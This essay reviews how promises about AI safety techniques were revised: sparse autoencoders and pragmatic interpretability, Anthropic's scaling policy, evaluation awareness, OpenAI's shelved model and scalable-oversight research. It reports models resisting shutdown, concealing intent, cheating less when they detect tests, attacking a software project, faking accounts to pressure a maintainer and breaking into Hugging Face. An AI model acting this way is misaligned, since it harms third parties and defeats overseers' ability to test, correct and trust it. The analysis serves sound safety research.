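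Stricter measures also seem to have followed work on AI evaluations, although the technique was imperfect. OpenAI's "critical" rating of an unreleased model helped bring about its tighter controls of August 2026, although the company was also responding to its models' attack on Hugging Face. The EU's Code of Practice covers models that deceive their testers, a danger that Shevlane's group had warned of in 2023.

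The promise of a future technique can also be a reason to act sooner. Amodei, for example, argued that chip export controls, a measure already available, could give interpretability more time to develop.

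## How the promise of interpretability was revised

Funders and legislators who are waiting for a better safety technique need to know when it has fallen behind, and they often depend on the people who promised it to tell them. Those people can set a later date, promise a smaller benefit, choose a new measure of success, place their hopes in another technique, or openly withdraw the promise.

Suppose a company promises that by 2028 it will have a lie detector that catches 95 per cent of an AI model's lies. In 2028 the detector doesn't work well enough. The table shows what the company could say next.

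| Revision | What the company says in 2028 | How this protects its credibility | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later date | The detector will be ready in 2031 | The promised benefit stays the same | Listeners trust the new date less, and a second delay does more harm |
| Smaller benefit | It will catch careless lies but not well-planned ones | The company can deliver something and looks candid | Funders who paid for the full benefit may feel misled |
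| New measure | The real test is whether the detector helps human investigators | The old failures no longer count | The company seems to be moving the goalposts, unless it can explain what was wrong with the old measure |
| Transfer | A different kind of detector looks more promising | People blame the old technique and keep their hopes | This gets less convincing each time |
| Withdrawal | We no longer expect to build one | The company earns a reputation for honesty | It may lose the money, staff and influence that the promise brought in |

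The easiest way to revise a promise is often to transfer it to another technique. Some supporters of pig organ transplants moved their hopes to stem cells, and climate modellers added bioenergy when carbon capture alone was no longer enough. Both groups kept their larger hope.

Setting a later date or trying something else doesn't reveal researchers' motives, since they should also do these things when they learn that a problem is harder than they thought.

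### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to provide

Interpretability researchers had already revised their hopes once before they took up sparse autoencoders. Amodei recounts that between 2014 and 2020 they found single neurons in image models that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels. In language models, however, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each as a combination of neurons. If one concept activates neurons A and B, and another activates B and C, someone who watches only neuron B can't tell which concept is present.

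A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a simple neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its first half converts a set of activations, *x*, into a long list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half has a fixed pattern of activations, *d*, for each feature, and adds these patterns together in proportion to their strengths to make a copy of the original:

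copy of *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant.

Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

(distance between *x* and its copy)² + λ × (number of features in use).

A larger λ produces a shorter list of features, which is easier to read but gives a worse copy.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it might reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then label it, often with help from another AI model. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

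The larger hope was for a complete dictionary of the concepts a model uses, so that an inspector could read any of its activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in this. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) then reported a "Pareto improvement" on existing designs, meaning that the new design copied activations better with the same number of features, or equally well with fewer.

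### Tests against a simpler method

In March 2025 the same team published a more practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that sparse autoencoders should already make some useful task easier if they were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model. They tested them on detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2, a Google chat model, had a harmful purpose.

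The researchers compared two kinds of probe. An ordinary linear probe could use all the activations at one layer of the model, while the others could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and instructions that were not in the training set.

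The linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts than probes with a few meaningful features, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had thought the linear probe would pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

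Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, to see whether the autoencoder was losing information. Using the copy made almost no difference on the training data, but it lowered the score on unfamiliar prompts by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the extra training. The copy was missing information that helped the probe recognise harmful intent.

This was only one task, and perhaps a poor test of the autoencoders, since the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoders also helped the researchers find flaws in the data, a benefit the scores don't show. One feature responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

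Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in other tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that they sometimes beat simple methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find the kind of dataset fault that the question-mark feature had exposed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and they recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Results may differ for real activations, but the same check can't be run on them because their true features are unknown.

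Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had overinvested in them. They kept the tool for exploratory work, such as investigating unexplained failures, which in the table's terms is a smaller promised benefit.

### The move to "pragmatic interpretability"

The team made a larger revision in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda and colleagues explained why they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They still considered anything close to it far out of reach, and no longer thought it necessary for AGI to go well. They answered "Maybe?" to the objection that they were just giving up, and conceded that, strictly speaking, they were giving up on the ambitious goal.

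They also admitted that their earlier measures of progress had not been very informative. For much of 2024 they had tried to get better copies from fewer features. But a perfect copy was unrealistic, and they didn't know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In the first six months after Anthropic published an influential paper on the method, they learned little about whether it could make any activation readable, which they called a significant tactical error. Their published designs were better by the usual measure, but that measure had little connection with the promised benefit. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* makes the same complaint about most studies of autoencoders.

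Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable version of it that they can study in today's models (a "proxy task"), and try the simplest methods first. In their post's leading example, researchers at Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a simpler technique.

In another example, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The case supports the team's advice, but it is slightly awkward for an interpretability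 programme, because the researchers solved the problem by reading and rewriting text, without needing access to the model's internals.

The team openly gave up on full reverse-engineering, but otherwise it promised a smaller benefit, chose a new measure and shifted some of its hopes to simpler tools. The new measure is stricter than the old one in that a simple method can now outperform a complicated one. It is looser in that researchers on exploratory projects may choose the proxy task after seeing their results, and almost any finding will look useful on a task chosen to suit it. The team recognises a related danger, that researchers will do well on a proxy without solving the real problem, and advises them to keep checking for this.

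### Whether the field gave up too soon or too late

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging software by printing occasional messages, each of which gives only a small clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that understanding should outlast tricks that happen to work on current models, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

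Gao thinks the field has good measures of progress. One is to replace a feature's real activations with those that its written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest versions of such tests. Gao takes this as a sign of how much room there is for progress, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that the goal is impossible.

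Gao's best evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI got these explanations by training new models with very few connections, and it isn't clear that existing models can be explained as simply. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and describes a long path to understanding the most powerful models.

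One reader replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader didn't see how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao settled for answers that were only more reliable than those from other methods. Gao sets no date and grants that full understanding may be impossible, and so presents the ambitious programme as a research aim more than a promise.

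Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, disliked the pragmatic approach for another reason. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, he wrote that most of AI safety no longer aspired to solve misalignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than some other work, but a step in the same direction. In his view, researchers who choose projects by their expected impact within ten years would have turned down the work of Newton or Darwin. He worried most that newcomers would give up on understanding intelligence deeply without knowing that anyone had ever aimed for it.

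Others in the discussion answered that most progress comes from small steps, which could greatly reduce the risk. The Google DeepMind team accepts part of Ngo's argument. It wants some researchers to continue with curiosity-driven science, but thinks too many already choose it because they enjoy it.

Dan Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since "most people pivot quietly", and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". His claim has some support, because he had left interpretability out of a published list of safety research problems years earlier. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe earlier disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different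 dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one mechanism in a model with 70 billion parameters, but their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

Each new technique seems to have revived the hope that the last one had disappointed. The success of linear probes is consistent with Hendrycks's preference for representation engineering. But his and Hiscott's verdict that interpretability had produced almost no returns has become harder to defend since Anthropic began using interpretability to audit new models, even if some of the tools are not mechanistic in Hendrycks and Hiscott's sense.

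### Anthropic's progress towards its 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems "by 2027". As of early December 2026, that deadline is either weeks or about a year away, depending on whether it means the start or the end of 2027.

Interpretability has become a normal part of Anthropic's safety testing. In October 2026 the company reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability. Interpretability tools have helped its researchers find several problems that they would have missed by looking only at what a model wrote.

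*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

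The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found more serious signs. According to *Section 4a* of an online summary of its system card, the model's activations regularly showed concealment and strategic manipulation while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning contained no hint of them. Sparse autoencoders contributed to this work. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, lists features that researchers labelled "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". This is consistent with Google DeepMind's results, because Smith and colleagues found autoencoders poor at detecting something they had already defined but expected them to remain useful for exploring behaviour that nobody yet understood.

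Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Using interpretability, it also found that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which makes an innocent misunderstanding a less likely explanation. In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) described a new way to read the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output.

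Amodei hoped interpretability would produce findings like these. Researchers have also made progress in finding faults planted in models on purpose. In the exercise he cited, some teams could search the training data for suspicious documents, and the Google DeepMind team doubted that their methods would work on a real case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents that were investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

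Less is known about what the tools have missed, because a list of successful findings leaves out the problems researchers failed to find. Real incidents provide some clues. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in a July 2026 test, with some safeguards off, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic had known in June that the model could be reckless, but that is much less specific than a prediction that it would deceive a stranger. Lindsey writes that such incidents have created a growing need for forensic investigation. In such investigations, interpretability can explain a problem that someone has already noticed, whereas the 2027 goal was to detect problems.

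Tests on models with planted faults could show how reliable interpretability tools are. In the May 2026 version of its roadmap, Anthropic said it would use interpretability findings when assessing new models' alignment and check its methods on intentionally misaligned models, with a target date of 1 October. It later reported that it had tested its arguments about alignment on such models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic's published evidence suggests that it can use interpretability to detect some important problems, but it hasn't shown that it can do so reliably or detect most of them.

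Researchers at the company are still debating which parts of a model to study. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made a new case for studying single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs, but it contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 per cent or less of sampled cases. In *Part 2*, they tested neurons on practical tasks in models with public weights. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders partly because neurons seemed unreadable, so this work restores some of the original hope for neurons.

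Anthropic seems to have replaced the 2027 goal in practice without publicly retiring it. Neither the roadmap's current goals nor its change log mentions it. The roadmap's alignment goal required much less of interpretability, since an assessment could include interpretability findings without detecting most problems. In October the company retired even that goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Lindsey's team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. These aims offer a smaller benefit than Amodei's goal and have a new measure of success.

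### Learning, or protecting the promise?

Google DeepMind's team seems to have revised its promise because it learned from its results. It made a prediction, reported that the opposite had happened, explained what was wrong with its old measure and changed its work. The admission gave critics like Hendrycks something to quote. The team also benefited from exchanging a goal it might never reach for tasks on which it could succeed, but it could still have learned from its results.

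Anthropic's revision is harder to judge. Lindsey explains it mainly by changes in the models, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have caused incidents that need investigating. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if the older programme had been going well, so they don't show whether the team still thinks full understanding is achievable. The roadmap says Anthropic stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed, but it doesn't explain why the company did less testing on misaligned models than it had intended. Anthropic has said it will try to avoid lowering its goals "because we simply can't execute", but outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

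The clearest evidence would be a public assessment of whether Anthropic met the 2027 goal, and by what test. If the date passes without one, the company will have avoided the consequences of admitting any failure, whatever its researchers have learned privately.

Independent tests would also help. Outsiders could plant many kinds of faults in a model, have Anthropic's researchers look for them with and without interpretability tools, and publish every result. If the tools rarely found anything that a careful reader of the model's output would have missed, and the company kept promoting them in the same terms, that would suggest it was protecting the promise. The roadmap describes a commitment to embed independent evaluators in the company, and they could run such a test.

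Internal records from before the revision could show what each team would have counted as failure. If a team changed its measure because good scores had failed to predict practical success, it was probably learning. A team that changed its measure only after its scores had fallen, and then chose one on which it was already doing well, was more likely protecting itself.

Lindsey and Nanda wrote mainly for other researchers, so investors and legislators may not know about the revision and may still expect the MRI scanner for AI that Amodei described. A company that doesn't correct them would keep benefiting from the old promise even though its researchers had moved on from it. Comparing what Anthropic tells investors and governments in 2027 with what its interpretability team publishes would show whether this is happening.

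## How the promises of evaluations and scalable oversight were revised

In 2023 the promise of evaluations was that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, and that safeguards or a pause would follow. The first part was a claim about a technique, and the second was a conditional commitment that could be only as reliable as the test that triggered it. If testers couldn't tell whether a model had become dangerous, the company would need some other basis for deciding whether to act.

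### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, so outsiders can trace what happened to each commitment. The policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most demanding clause of the original, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

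The table lists the main changes, most of them from the revision history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Date | Version | Main change | Effect on the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Levels of capability trigger safeguards or a pause | Original promise |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three | Loosened |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | Extended |
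| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Public goals and regular Risk Reports replace the commitment to pause | Largely dropped |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Clarified |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Tightened |
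| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Redefined |

Early warning was the first part of the promise to be revised. Anthropic had wanted its tests to give warning before a model reached the dangerous level, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 it admitted that it hadn't designed one set of tests to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't confidently make such predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some standard ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests so that testers wouldn't have to rush.

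Anthropic kept its most concrete commitment in May 2025, when it activated the third level of safeguards, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard to exclude more insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, though insiders are among the people best placed to steal a model.

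In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained why it was rewriting the whole policy. It had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such studies finish. Where testers couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

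The same thing happened with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating such research, but added that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

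Other researchers support the complaint about the state of testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. It cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had largely stopped distinguishing the best models from one another. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

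Anthropic's other reasons, which had little to do with testing, were that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to provide the highest levels of safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

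Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports every three to six months and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a conditional element, in an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Time magazine reported that the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

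People disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that the old text clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic employees had never described it otherwise in conversation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later.

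Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the essay announcing these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

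These delays resemble those the 2023 policy promised, but the leaders chose them at their own discretion, not because a test had failed. They also weaken the argument that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A longer delay might have hurt the company more.

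By then Anthropic was also using forecasts to decide whether it had reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November in which the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A forecast can give a company more time to prepare than a test that detects the danger once it exists, but outsiders can't repeat a company's forecast of its unreleased models as they might repeat a test.

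### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make even a clear test result misleading. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, its measured rate of misalignment fell to 0 per cent. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's activations that accompanied its recognition of tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later used this experiment to argue for simple tools.

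The experiment is good evidence that the score of 0 per cent depended at least partly on the model's recognising that it was being tested. But the figure of 8 per cent isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Suppressing a pattern of activations may disturb more than the model's recognition of a test, and tempting situations are probably rarer in ordinary use.

By December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute also concluded that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

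A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and neither has to change what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results less valid. Anthropic encourages this consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

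Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognising a test affects a model's choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much better or worse these choices were than those the model would otherwise have made.

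A small experiment on another Anthropic model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a sentence at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The comparison covers only one environment and one sentence, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

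An invented example shows how much such behaviour could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, then in 1,000 test scenarios it will take only 40 to be real and will misbehave in about three of them. The testers would report a rate of 0.3 per cent. (The two percentages come from the cases above, but from different models and different kinds of test.)

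*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The researchers ran simulated versions of a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

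Anthropic now uses tests as one part of a longer argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The alignment assessment is one of four arguments for this judgment, and the others draw on experience with earlier models, on experiments with training processes that researchers deliberately made adversarial, and on how the company trained the models in question. Each argument by itself supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

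Anthropic's four arguments can together justify the stronger conclusion only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques. If ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, all ten will fail once in ten billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10 per cent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That could weaken more than one of the four arguments, because the company's confidence in earlier models presumably also rests partly on tests.

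### The model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that evaluations can still work comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of whether it reported its actions properly.

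This is close to what people promised in 2023. A company tested a model, got a bad result and gave up a launch that would probably have earned it money and attention. The faults also mattered in practice, because two months earlier OpenAI's agents had gone far beyond their assigned task and broken into Hugging Face.

A bad result is convincing even if models recognise tests, since a model that behaves badly when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't. A good result from the same tests would have been harder to interpret. OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor, and showing that a new model is worse than an old one is easier than showing that either is safe. The decision is therefore strong evidence that evaluations can find some faults in time, but it provides little evidence about models that pass.

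OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests had delayed its products by weeks but had not stopped them, as a developer would want when a test finds a fault early enough to fix. Outsiders could learn more from the decision if they knew what score would have been good enough.

### Debate, critique and weak supervisors

Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight that researchers have pursued. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards the one that the judge picks. Theorists have proved that, under idealised assumptions, honest debaters can win even against much stronger opponents.

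The best-known experiment appears in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about long stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judges couldn't see it. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time with a debate and 60 per cent without one. When weaker AI models judged, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent.

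These judges could have answered most of the questions if someone had shown them the story, whereas a person supervising a much more capable AI might not understand the relevant evidence. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters had read, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge and debaters had the same information.

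Engels and colleagues then studied how well models could supervise stronger ones in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They used the Elo system from chess to rate models' skill at supervising and at evading supervision in several games, and considered chains in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. When the supervised system was rated 400 points above its overseer, an advantage that would lead a chess player to expect about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game. It succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time when the overseer had to find a hidden weakness in computer code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Games are a crude substitute for real supervision, but even 52 per cent is far too low to rely on for a system that could do serious harm.

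Theorists have made more progress on one weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that the honest one knows there is a mistake but can't find it. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which one AI breaks a claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. Under certain assumptions, the honest side can win without finding the mistake. The result is mathematical and doesn't show whether trained models would behave as the theory requires.

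AI-assisted critique is simpler, since a person only has to decide whether a model's criticisms are right. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Its training data came from people who inserted errors into code written by ChatGPT and described each error as a reviewer would. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

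Critique has gone furthest into everyday use. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that an AI reviewer was checking its engineers' code, and that the engineers changed the code in response to roughly half of its comments. This is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many serious errors the reviewer missed, which matters most if people are going to trust code they no longer read closely.

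Weak-to-strong generalisation starts from the possibility that nobody will be able to judge the answers well. A weak supervisor trains a stronger model using labels that contain mistakes, and researchers check whether the stronger model learns what the supervisor meant or just copies the mistakes. Burns and colleagues studied this in December 2023 as part of OpenAI's Superalignment project. They stood in for the human supervisor with a small model and measured how much of the difference in ability the student recovered:

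share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. A student that scores 75 has recovered half of the gap between a supervisor's score of 60 and a ceiling of 90.

Burns and colleagues used a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4 on language tasks. With ordinary training, GPT-4 recovered about a quarter of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. A method that favoured GPT-4's own answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's raised this to nearly 80 per cent. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the stronger model usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Developers use such predictions to train their models, so weak supervision worked worst on a task close to its intended use.

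Some of these methods are also easier to adopt than others. Dung and Mai point out that developers now give a model most of its capabilities first and align it afterwards. Weak-to-strong generalisation and AI feedback fit this order, but debate, like iterated distillation and amplification, assumes that a model acquires its capabilities and alignment together. That may help explain why companies have used simple AI feedback widely but have made little use of debate.

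### AI systems as alignment researchers

None of these experiments came close to showing that people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. Hopes of doing so shifted to AI systems that would do the alignment research, an aim OpenAI had already set for Superalignment in 2023. Supporters expected such systems to work faster than people and in greater numbers, and perhaps to find better methods of oversight. But people would still have to judge the research, which they can't easily do unaided.

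The clearest test so far is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, which studied weak-to-strong generalisation. Two researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small open models. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent another five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings, with a score for each attempt. Their best method recovered 97 per cent of the gap, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

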